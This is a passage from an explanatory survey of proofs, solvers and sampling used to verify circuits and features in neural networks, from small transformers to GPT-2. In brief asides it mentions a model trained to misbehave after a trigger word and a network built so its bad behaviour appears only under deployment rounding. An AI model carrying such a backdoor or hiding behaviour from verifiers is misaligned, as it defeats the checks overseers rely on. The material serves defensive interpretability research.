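This explanation gives an error bound that is quick to compute. The part of the curve that needs a bound never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle of known width and position can be wrong by only a limited amount. Adding up these limits takes one step per neuron, and the result holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once. For the four frequencies, the bounds range from 48% to 70% of the average size of the correct value, below the 100% at which a bound would be vacuous.

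The actual errors were only 3% to 5%. The bound is much looser because a region where the rectangles overestimate the area often lies next to one where they underestimate it, and Yip and colleagues knew no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel. The bound also covers only the main nonlinear calculation in one layer, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for the whole model.

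The closer look revealed another gap in the earlier account. On that account, the model should be much less confident in its answer when the points for $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, because their average lies close to the centre of the circle. But a formula without this drop in confidence fitted the model's outputs better. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller signal in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer where the main signal is weak.

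### Two explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. For instance, swapping the first two objects and then moving the last to the front amounts to a single reordering. There are 120 reorderings, so the networks have 14,400 possible input pairs.

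One earlier team thought that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Another thought that each neuron sorts reorderings into families and treats the members of a family alike. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the two mechanisms as inconsistent with each other, though both had looked valid.

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. It involves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, much like the four corners of a tetrahedron in three dimensions. Every reordering of the five objects moves these points onto one another. Each neuron handles one pair of points, and a complete circuit has a neuron for all 25 pairs, counting a point paired with itself. Applying a reordering only changes which neuron handles which pair, so the circuit does essentially the same calculation for every input. This makes a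 short proof possible:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find its margin, the amount by which the right answer's score beats the next highest. The symmetry makes the margin the same for every input.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can stray from the ideal ones.
4. Count the inputs for which this limit is smaller than the margin. The real network must be right on all of them.

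An incorrect explanation only weakens the result, just as a bad guess about a network's parts does. It makes the limits in step 3 large, so few inputs count.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every input took 2.20 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and close to 0% for most of the others. A proof based on the theory of families guaranteed 0% for every network.

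Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many departed from the explanation. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others the neurons didn't share a setting that the symmetry depends on. The guarantee averaged 91.7% among the 55 networks with neither fault. All 100 networks fitted the looser descriptions from the earlier teams, so those descriptions couldn't have revealed these differences.

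### Grading an explanation by its proof

These results support using proofs to grade explanations. A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because one that was badly wrong about the network would have left large errors. The original evidence for the theory of families, which came from interventions on the network, was weaker. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the theory could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

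A poor bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because someone has to translate the explanation into a proof, and a clumsy translation loses some of what the explanation gets right. The theory of families, for instance, included correct observations about individual neurons, but its bound was still 0%.

The grade also has to combine a proof's length with the tightness of its bound. Across all the strategies of Gross and colleagues, proofs that relied on more understanding gave looser bounds, because they left out more detail. But among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern, and which the explanation therefore described more faithfully. This trend was clearest for one type of proof, where closeness to the pattern accounted for about 41% of the variation between models.

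Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers that each proof takes from the model without explaining them. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion unexplained, the one that checks combinations of three leaves about 16,000, and some of the shorter proofs leave about 4,000. This count measures how much of a model remains unexplained, which a test on sampled inputs can't do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and tests of circuits by intervention. They judged the methods by standards from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and concluded that compact proofs take many of these standards into account and are promising. Jaburi also worked on the reordering networks, so their assessment is not entirely independent.

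### Proofs from a dictionary of features

Every proof so far needed people to understand one kind of model and write a theorem about it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but a single list of active features has to reproduce the activations at many layers. The paper's main example is a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder for it has a dictionary of 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the network.

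In principle, the same method turns any such dictionary into a proof. For each text, the proof uses the list of active features to check how good the prediction would be if the activations exactly matched the dictionary's reconstruction. It then bounds, layer by layer, how far the real activations can differ from that reconstruction. To reduce computation, it works out each feature's effect separately and adds up the results, which introduces error when features interact.

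For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one feature and −1 from another. It outputs 2. If the proof considers only the stronger feature, it predicts 3, which is wrong by 1. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error can't exceed the total size of the inputs that the proof ignored. The paper turns this into a measure of interaction. If feature $i$ is the strongest at neuron $k$, the contribution of another feature $j$ to the error is

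$$I(i,j)=\frac{\|(W_{\text{out}})_k\|}{N}\,\big|u_j\,(W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{dec}}\hat e_j)_k\big|.$$

The part between the bars is the input that feature $j$, active at strength $u_j$, sends to the neuron. The fraction accounts for how strongly the neuron affects the rest of the model, with $N$ as a scale for the layer.

In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the total input to a neuron, counting positive and negative inputs alike. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the activations. The researchers then deleted all but the strongest feature at every neuron in one layer. This kept 10% of the full feature set's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with one trained under a moderate penalty. The strongest feature can differ for each neuron and each word, so the layer still uses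 many features overall.

A heavier penalty concentrated the input further but roughly halved the performance of the full set of features in that layer. The share of a layer's performance that the dictionary preserved also fell with depth, from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, even with every feature kept.

The measure has uses apart from proofs. The researchers used it to sort the 1,536 features into 73 groups that interact strongly. Given short descriptions of some features in a group, a language model picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. These groups might be a starting point in a search for modules, though a theme shared by a group's features doesn't show that the group works separately from the others. In a model trained to misbehave after a trigger word, the trigger caused unusually strong interactions.

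The bound is informative for a single layer of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. At each layer the proof has to assume that all the ignored inputs push in the same direction, and the resulting errors carry over into the next layer. There is also no complete treatment yet of attention or layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations between layers. According to the paper, tighter bounds will probably require longer proofs. Since the recipe needs a list of features for every text, even a tight bound would cover only the texts in a chosen dataset. The short proofs about the largest of 20 numbers covered every possible input because people had found a rule that holds for all of them, but nobody has a comparable rule for ordinary language.

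## Checking parts of image and text classifiers with solvers and sampling

Solvers can prove that a small part of an image classifier gives nearly the same score as the whole network, but so far only for tiny changes to a few images at a time. Sampling can handle larger networks and a much wider range of inputs, but it can't rule out some disagreement with the whole network. One study used sampling to test whether each of four trained classifiers splits into distinct parts that together behave like the original, and only one passed.

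### Running a circuit beside the network

The compact proofs about small transformers relied on theorems that people wrote by hand. Hadad, Katz and Bassan let a solver do the work instead in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program starts with a full image classifier and goes through its components one by one. It removes a component only if the solver proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network everywhere in a region around a chosen image $x$:

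$$|f_C(z)-f_G(z)|\le\delta\quad\text{whenever every pixel value of } z \text{ is within } \epsilon \text{ of that in } x.$$

Here $f_G(z)$ is the full network's score for the correct class, $f_C(z)$ is the circuit's score, and $\delta$ is the tolerance.

Solvers normally check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into one. The circuit is a copy of the network in which every removed component outputs a constant, usually zero, and it receives the same input as the full network. α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the 2026 competition, then searches the region for an input on which the two scores differ by more than $\delta$. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit passes.

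The two-neuron network from earlier, $y=\text{ReLU}(x)-2\,\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, shows why the size of the region matters. Suppose the circuit keeps only the first neuron and the test input is $x=0.45$. The second neuron is inactive there, so the circuit and the network both output 0.45. They still agree exactly if $x$ can vary by 0.05, but if it can vary by 0.2, it can reach 0.65, where the circuit outputs 0.65 and the network outputs 0.35. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit passes on the single input but fails over the larger region.

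### Varying the removed components

Setting a removed component to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because it may never output zero in normal use. Gao and colleagues used averages instead, but an average is also a single fixed value. Hadad and colleagues therefore have a second test, in which the circuit runs on the original image while the removed components take the values they would have on any other image in the region. In this test, the two copies in the joint network receive different inputs, and extra connections carry the removed components' values from the full copy to the circuit.

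In the two-neuron example, $x$ stays at 0.45, and the second neuron can take any value it takes for inputs from 0.25 to 0.65. These values run from 0 to 0.15, so the output can fall from 0.45 to 0.15, and the circuit fails this test too.

The second test gets easier to pass as the region shrinks. If the region contained only the original image, every removed component would keep its real value, and even an empty circuit would pass. When Hadad and colleagues later combined the two tests, one run returned an empty circuit, which they left out of their results.

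### Results for four small networks

The smallest of the four networks by number of weights recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) with 34 neurons. Of the other three, one classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), one classifies German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from runway images (TaxiNet). Their components are filters instead of neurons. For each network, Hadad and colleagues took at least 100 sets of three test images and looked for a separate circuit for each set.

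For comparison, they also ran the same search without a solver, checking agreement only on the three images. The table shows how often the solver found that the resulting "sampled" circuits lost agreement somewhere in the region.

| Network | Largest pixel change ε | Tolerance δ | Sampled circuits that lost agreement | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
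| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 80.8% | 12.6 of 34 | 15.8 of 34 | 10 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 53.5% | 16.5 of 72 | 19.2 of 72 | 50 min |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 72.4% | 28.9 of 48 | 29.6 of 48 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 90.5% | 5.8 of 8 | 6.8 of 8 | 3 min |

Adding a few components was usually enough to give a fragile circuit a guarantee. Circuits with guarantees took longer to produce than the sampled ones, which took about a third of a second or less. But three images are a very small sample. An ordinary search for adversarial inputs might have exposed many of the same failures without a solver, though it couldn't have proved that none remained.

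The tolerances are also loose. In a typical classifier, raising one class's score by 2 multiplies its odds against any other class by about 7, and raising it by 5 multiplies them by about 150.

In the second test, Hadad and colleagues compared proved circuits with circuits found by setting the removed components to zero or to their averages:

| Network | ε | δ | Lost agreement, zeros | Lost agreement, averages | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
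|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 42.0% | 44.3% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 53.6% | 66.7% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 min |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 62.0% | 59.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 42.9% | 36.7% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 min |

These rates exclude cases where the solver timed out, which were 31% for CIFAR-10. The proved CIFAR-10 circuits kept nearly all the filters, so they simplify the network very little.

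Larger regions make the problem worse. When each MNIST pixel value could change by 0.05, every sampled circuit failed the first test, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 neurons. Nine of the network's 34 neurons are outputs for the other digits, which can't affect the one score that the test compares, so no circuit needs more than 25 neurons. The extra neurons suggest that the solver often failed to prove that removing a neuron was harmless. The size of a proved circuit therefore depends partly on the solver.

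Another problem with comparing a single score is that the circuit may match the correct digit's score while giving a different digit a higher one. Hadad and colleagues also tried requiring all ten MNIST scores to stay within 4 of the originals. The proved circuits then kept 28 neurons on average, and 94% of the sampled circuits failed.

### From agreement to a safety proof

A proof about a circuit can help verify the full network if the proof covers everything the full network might do. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes such a proof in two parts. The first part shows that the requirement holds for a simpler network. The second shows that the simpler network over-approximates the original, so the requirement must also hold for the original.

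A proved circuit can serve as the simpler network if we widen its outputs by the tolerance. Suppose all ten of its scores are within 4 of the full network's. The full network could then score the correct digit 4 lower and another digit 4 higher, so the circuit must score the correct digit more than 8 above every other digit to guarantee the full network's label.

This doesn't save work the first time, because the agreement proof already requires the solver to analyse the full network together with the circuit. For one requirement, checking the full network directly would usually be simpler. The circuit could save work if engineers wanted to check many requirements over the same region, but Hadad and colleagues didn't test this.

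### Four meanings of "smallest"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six nodes that receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. The network combines its nodes by XOR, so it outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0.$$

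The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit works if it also outputs $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

| Notion | What it requires of a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $v_1,v_2,v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $v_2,v_4$ |
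| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | $v_1$ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because removing $v_1$ breaks it, even though $v_6$ does nothing. Hadad and colleagues give the first five nodes as their example, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit $v_1,v_2,v_3$ breaks if any one node is removed, but it still works if $v_2$ and $v_3$ are removed together. No node or group of nodes can be removed from the circuit $v_2,v_4$, since $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, but it is twice as large as $v_1$ alone.

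The circuits $v_1$ and $v_2,v_4$ share no nodes, yet both match the network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in trained networks. Even proving that a circuit agrees with the network on every input doesn't remove this ambiguity.

Stricter notions of minimality generally take more solver calls. For 34 neurons, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six calls. Going through the neurons once takes 34 calls, and repeating this until no single neuron can be removed takes at most 595. None of these procedures is certain to find a subset-minimal circuit.

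One pass is enough for subset-minimality if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The six-node network doesn't have this property, because $v_1$ works alone but fails when we add $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if a circuit must pass both of their tests at once, the region for the removed components contains the region for the inputs, and any mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. The last condition is hard for a real network to meet. For example, if one neuron outputs $x$ and another outputs $1-x$, each can output 1, but no input makes both do so at once.

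Under the same conditions, the solver can also find a lower limit on the size of a working circuit. It searches for small groups of neurons whose removal breaks agreement, because every working circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such group. The MNIST network has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons to check. Hadad and colleagues did this for 50 single images, and in some cases the circuit from one pass matched the limit.

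### A contract for splitting a classifier

Finding a circuit for three images does not show that the whole network consists of modules. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) ask whether a trained classifier can be split into smaller classifiers, one for each class, without changing its decisions. They focus on inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change can switch the label, because two classifiers with the same overall accuracy may differ most there.

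Their contract has three conditions, where $S_k$ is the set of neurons or channels in part $k$ and $S$ is the set in the full network:

1. The parts together give a different label from the full network on at most 10% of inputs near the boundary.
2. Any two parts have limited overlap: $|S_i\cap S_j|/|S_i\cup S_j|\le0.5$.
3. Each part is substantially smaller than the network: $|S_k|/|S|\le0.7$.

To build the parts, Lee and colleagues start with one copy of the network for each class. They change training inputs until the label flips, then repeatedly halve the distance between an input with the old label and one with the new label to get inputs very close to the boundary. They train a mask for each copy on both these inputs and the ordinary ones. The mask deletes half the copy's neurons or channels and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The part with the highest score for its own class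 decides the label.

No one can list every input near the boundary, so the test uses the 20% of sampled inputs on which the full network's top two scores are closest. Lee and colleagues tried BERT-small, a small language transformer, on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 types (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four topics (AG News).

| Task | Disagreement | With the margin for sampling error | Largest overlap | Share deleted | Result |
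|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | 0.052 | 0.064 | 0.363 | 50% | Pass |
| AG News | 0.213 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 50% | Fail |

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, and its size implies that the test used about 14,000 encyclopedia entries and 1,500 news stories near the boundary. The result for DBPedia-14 is therefore a statistical bound, not a proof, and the parts label about 730 of the sampled entries differently from the full network. The margin covers only sampling error, not the possibility that inputs with close scores poorly represent the real neighbourhood of the boundary, and Lee and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

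The parts also varied widely around this average. One of the 14 disagreed with the original on 51% of its boundary inputs, while the median was 7%. The other parts can outvote it, which is enough to meet the contract, but the disagreement would be a problem for anyone who wanted to verify or reuse that part by itself.

### Agreement without separate parts

Fourteen complete copies of a network would agree with it perfectly and would not be modular at all. The other two conditions are there to exclude this kind of solution. Lee and colleagues show that ordinary pruning methods, which delete the less important weights or neurons, come close to it in practice. They applied several methods to the DBPedia-14 model, each time deleting half of every part:

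| Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks, all neurons equal at the start | 0.052 | 0.363 |
| Learned masks, favouring large weights at the start | 0.127 | 0.922 |
| Wanda, deleting single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, deleting whole neurons | 0.380 | 0.989 |
| Mutual information, deleting whole neurons | 0.349 | 0.867 |

Wanda, a standard pruning method, gave the best agreement when it deleted individual weights. But the 14 parts it produced overlapped by over 99%, so they were nearly identical. The agreement shows that the model can do without half its weights, not that it has a separate mechanism for each class.

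However, the overlap condition is easy to meet. Two randomly chosen halves of a network share about a quarter of its neurons, which gives an overlap of 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. The largest overlap in the successful split was 0.36, so those two parts were no more distinct than random halves, and each shared more than half its neurons with the other. The experiment shows that different halves of the network can recognize different classes, which is a weaker result than finding a small set of neurons specific to each class.

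It is also unclear whether such a split makes verification faster. Lee and colleagues say in their introduction that decomposition significantly improves the scalability of verification, but they report no solver runs or verification times and leave the question to future work. Each part has half the neurons, which could greatly reduce the search. But there are 14 of them, all receiving the same input, and a proof about the label has to compare their scores. The proof would also apply only to the split model, which labels some inputs differently from the original.

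### Image classifiers before and after special training

Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers on CIFAR-10: ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer. Both classifiers failed the contract in every setting tested, although the paper doesn't include the numbers. When the researchers deleted whole neurons or channels, the parts were distinct but too many labels changed. Deleting single weights could preserve the labels, but the parts then overlapped almost completely.

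Lee and colleagues think that language transformers keep the information about each class in fairly separate places, while vision models spread it over shared features. This may be right, but the evidence about language transformers comes from one small model, with success on only one of two tasks. They suggest that the AG News task may have failed because each of its four parts has to cover a broader range of texts, and they acknowledge that the two datasets differ in many other ways.

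Developers can make image classifiers much more separable by training them for it. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) add three terms to the quantity that training reduces. The first rewards a layer for activating similar neurons for images of the same class, and the second for activating different neurons for different classes. The third penalises activity in general, so that neurons which contribute little become inactive. For example, if cats produce activations of (3, 1) in two neurons and ships produce (1, 2), the similarity between them is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. If training changes these to (3, 0) and (0, 2), the similarity is 0, and each class has its own neuron.

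After training, Ngo and colleagues extract a module for each class, made up of the neurons that are often active for that class. Across three convolutional networks and five image datasets, the modules had as little as 2.1% of the model's weights and overlapped by only 1.4%, and accuracy was about the same as before. These modules are far more distinct than the halves of BERT-small.

But accuracy is a weaker test than agreement. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on as many as 20% of them. Ngo and colleagues also selected neurons by how often they are active on sample images, so a neuron that matters only for unusual images could be missing from its module. A solver could look for such cases, and since the modules are so small, this would be a good test of whether modular training reduces the computation that verification needs.

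### Stable circuits that don't match

A certificate can also cover how researchers found a circuit instead of what the circuit computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of data and measures how much the circuit varies when the sample changes. Many circuits are fragile. For instance, rewording the prompts that define a task can noticeably change the circuit that a popular method finds.

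Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by repeating the search many times in *Certified Circuits*. For an image class such as crocodiles, they run an existing search method on 1,000 random selections of the example images, leaving out each image with a probability of 60%. A component enters the final circuit if it is selected often enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that its true selection rate is above 95%. This guarantees that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decision about that component. With larger datasets and other settings, the guarantee can cover up to 59 such changes.

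This method works on models such as GPT-2 small and the image classifier ResNet-101, which are much larger than the models whose circuits were checked with solvers. It certifies that a circuit is stable, but not that the circuit agrees with the full network. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, the circuits from ResNet-101 were right 94% of the time and the full network was right only 7% of the time, so they must have given different answers on most of the photographs.

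Anani and colleagues present the higher accuracy as a strength, and it may be one for someone who wants to detect a single class. But it is partly a result of testing each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. An auditor who used the crocodile circuit to predict the full network's output on these photographs would usually be wrong.

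### What a solver and a sample can each cover

The solver proofs by Hadad and colleagues allow no exceptions, but they cover only small regions around three images. Another person's handwritten 7 differs from the original by far more than 0.01 in many pixels, so it is outside the region. The researchers also looked for a new circuit for each set of images, so they didn't establish that any one circuit is how the network recognises a 7.

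A sample covers the whole range of inputs that people collect, and the size of the network hardly affects how many examples are needed. The 14,000 encyclopedia entries are enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within about one percentage point, but only for texts from the same source.

The two methods can also be combined. Suppose we fix a circuit for the digit 7 in advance, draw 100 new images of 7s at random, and use a solver to try to prove that the circuit agrees with the network throughout a small region around each image. If all 100 proofs succeed, the earlier $3/n$ rule gives 95% confidence that the two agree throughout the regions around at least 97% of such images. With the 45-second limit per proof that Hadad and colleagues used for most of their checks, this would take at most 75 minutes. The guarantee would extend beyond the images used to find the circuit, but an attacker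 could still look for failures among the remaining 3%.

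## Formal checks on circuits and features in language models

In 2026, researchers proved exact statements about circuits and features in language models with more than 100 million parameters. One study rebuilt part of a model so that it could verify, on 1,280 listed prompts, a circuit that closes quotation marks. Another bounded how far interpretable copies of single layers can differ from the originals when someone rewords a sentence. Neither result guarantees how an unmodified language model will behave.

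### Four properties of a circuit

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) defines four properties that one can try to prove about a circuit. The circuit's task is to choose between two tokens, such as a single and a double closing quotation mark. Its answer is whichever of the two scores higher, even if a third token scores higher still. In the table, $d_C(x)$ is the answer of circuit $C$ on prompt $x$, $P(x)$ is the answer of a short reference program, and $D$ is the domain, a fixed list of prompts.

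| Property | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Agreement | $d_C(x)=P(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$ |
| Invariance | $d_C(x)=d_C(x')$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ in $D$ differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the quoted words |
| Edge necessity | For every connection in $C$, deleting it changes the answer on at least one $x$ in $D$ |
| Robustness | For every $x$ in $D$, the answer stays the same if each of the circuit's final activations changes by at most $\epsilon$ |

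Robustness is easy to check if each token's score is a weighted sum of the final activations. Let $m$ be the winning token's lead, and let $u$ be the list of differences between the two tokens' weights. Changing every activation by at most $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\epsilon\|u\|_1$, where $\|u\|_1$ adds up the sizes of the numbers in $u$. The answer is therefore safe exactly when

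$$m>\epsilon\|u\|_1.$$

For example, if the differences are 2, −1 and 0.5, their sizes add up to 3.5, and a lead of 0.07 is safe against any change smaller than 0.02.

### Making a GPT-2-sized model easier to encode

Solvers work best with weighted sums, comparisons and functions made of straight pieces, like the ReLU. A standard transformer also contains exponentials, square roots and divisions. Somani, an independent researcher, trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and replaced three of its steps:

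- Sparsemax took the place of softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0.
- LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant, took the place of a smooth activation function.
- A fixed rescaling took the place of layer normalisation, which rescales activations by an amount that depends on the input. Somani phased out all 25 normalisation steps during extra training, then merged the fixed versions into the neighbouring weights.

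The changes worsened performance only slightly. Perplexity, roughly the number of likely options a model has for the next token, was 24.7 on web text, compared with 23.0 for a standard model. Removing normalisation accounted for only about 0.2 of the difference.

At this size, Somani could not verify circuits that still contained attention heads. An attention head calculates its scores by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the prompt, and products of unknowns are much harder for a solver than weighted sums.

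### Searching for small circuits

Before changing any heads, Somani searched for small circuits by deleting connections. In each round, he chose a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on new prompts.

| Prompts used to choose the circuit | Quotation circuit, new prompts right | Bracket circuit, new prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
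| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The final bracket circuit was perfect only because it kept 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so the search had isolated almost nothing. The final quotation circuit had only 17 connections but made one mistake.

Both tasks require the model to find an opening mark and copy its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference to how this particular model spreads the two behaviours across its parts. If so, a task's simplicity does not show whether a small exact circuit for it exists.

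### Replacing attention heads with programs

To build a circuit that could be verified, Somani then took an earlier version of the quotation circuit, which had two attention heads, and replaced the scoring step in each head with a short program. The program selects which tokens to attend to using only their identities and positions, for instance by finding a quotation mark. The selection is fixed for any prompt, which removes the products that made verification difficult. Each head still uses learned weights to copy information from the selected tokens.

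The replacement made some answers wrong. Retraining the whole model corrected them, but through a backup route that didn't need the programs. The model closed quotations just as well with both programs deleted. Somani then removed the two original heads from the model as it was before the replacement. It still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so most of the backup route already existed.

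His solution was to freeze every weight outside the program heads and train only the weights that carry their output. If someone deletes the programs, the contribution of these trained weights disappears too. Training therefore can't create a new way around the programs, though the old backup route remains. Another search then showed that one of the two heads was unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections:

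$$\text{token embeddings}\to\text{first layer of neurons}\to\text{program head}\to\text{scores}.$$

Perplexity rose again, to 25.6.

Other researchers have replaced far more heads with programs, but with looser standards. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write 1,664 Python programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. However, in one model, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so many of the replaced heads may have mattered little. A proof would also need a limit on how far each program can differ from the head it replaces.

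### What the proof covers

All four properties held for the three-connection circuit on all 1,280 prompts, and the check took 67 seconds. The smallest change to the final activations that could alter any answer was about 0.015, above the required 0.01.

Three of the four results add less than they seem to. With the prompt fixed, the circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions, so the solver has nothing to search. Checking agreement therefore amounts to running the circuit on every prompt in the list, and Somani accepts that listing the prompts is enough for this part. Agreement also implies invariance, because the reference program's output depends only on the opening mark. Since the connections form a chain, cutting any of them should make the circuit give the same answer on every prompt, which would be wrong for half of them. Tests on 640 prompts confirmed that each connection is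 necessary.

Robustness covers infinitely many changes to the activations at the very end of the circuit, but it doesn't cover new prompts. Somani chose and adjusted the circuit using the same 1,280 prompts, and he reports that a very short artificial input outside that set is a counterexample.

A solver was more useful in a related experiment, in which Somani checked proposed programs against small networks trained to imitate existing circuits. One program for quotations matched every example in the dataset, but the solver found an input, `!"!`, on which the program and the circuit gave different answers.

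Somani states explicitly that the verified object is a constructed one. He doesn't claim that the original model closes quotations this way, that the circuit is right on other prompts, or that the whole language model is verified. The proof also uses exact fractions, whereas computers run networks with rounded numbers. The largest difference in a score that he measured between the two was about 0.00000001. That is reassuring for an honestly built model, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that an attacker could design a network whose bad behaviour appears only with the rounding used in deployment.

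### Attention heads in the original GPT-2

Researchers can prove some properties of heads that nobody has rebuilt. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detectors of repeated words. They took 60 sentences containing a repeated name and allowed every number in the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input, to change by up to 0.0005. They tried to prove that each head would still attend most to the same token.

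The checks succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head but on only one for the other, which had followed the expected pattern on just 36 sentences even without any changes. Tested as a pair, the two heads passed on one sentence, while another pair in the same layer passed on all 60.

The method is more precise because it uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have weights between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Considered separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the first token has at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first token always has the largest weight.

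These changes are much smaller than those made by replacing a word. Even changes two to four times larger cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the bound from samples and enlarge that estimate by a safety factor, so the results for deeper layers are not strict proofs.

### Comparing a layer with its stand-in

Researchers often read features from a second network that imitates part of the model, and the features are informative only if the imitation is good. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study two kinds of these networks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder receives the same input as a layer's neurons and imitates their output. Both use a few active features from a large dictionary.

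They call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the original if no number in its output is ever wrong by more than $\delta$:

$$\|h-\text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{or}\quad\|\text{MLP}(h)-\text{TC}(h)\|_\infty\le\delta\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}.$$

Here SAE is the sparse autoencoder, TC is the transcoder, and MLP is the layer of neurons that the transcoder imitates.

Ladner and Althoff built the set $\mathcal{H}$ from paraphrases. For each sentence, they wrote several versions, recorded the model's activations at one chosen word, and took the smallest box containing all of these activations. This box also contains many points that no sentence produces. For example, if two versions give the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box also includes (0, 0) and (1, 1).

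To bound $\delta$, they use reachability analysis, which passes the whole box through the network at once. They represent the box as a zonotope, which is a centre plus a list of directions, each scaled by any number from −1 to 1. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another exactly. They replace nonlinear functions with straight-line approximations, as in linear bound propagation, and add an interval to cover the error. They also analyse the layer and the stand-in together, as Hadad and colleagues did with circuits, so that the bound accounts for their shared input.

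The verifier gives an upper limit on the worst error, and a search for bad points in the box gives a lower limit. Both limits were higher in GPT-2's later layers, so the stand-ins for those layers must be less accurate. A loose verifier would have raised only the upper limit. The method also worked on a stand-in with 131,072 features for a layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model about ten times larger than GPT-2, though the limits were further apart.

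### Features that disappear under paraphrase

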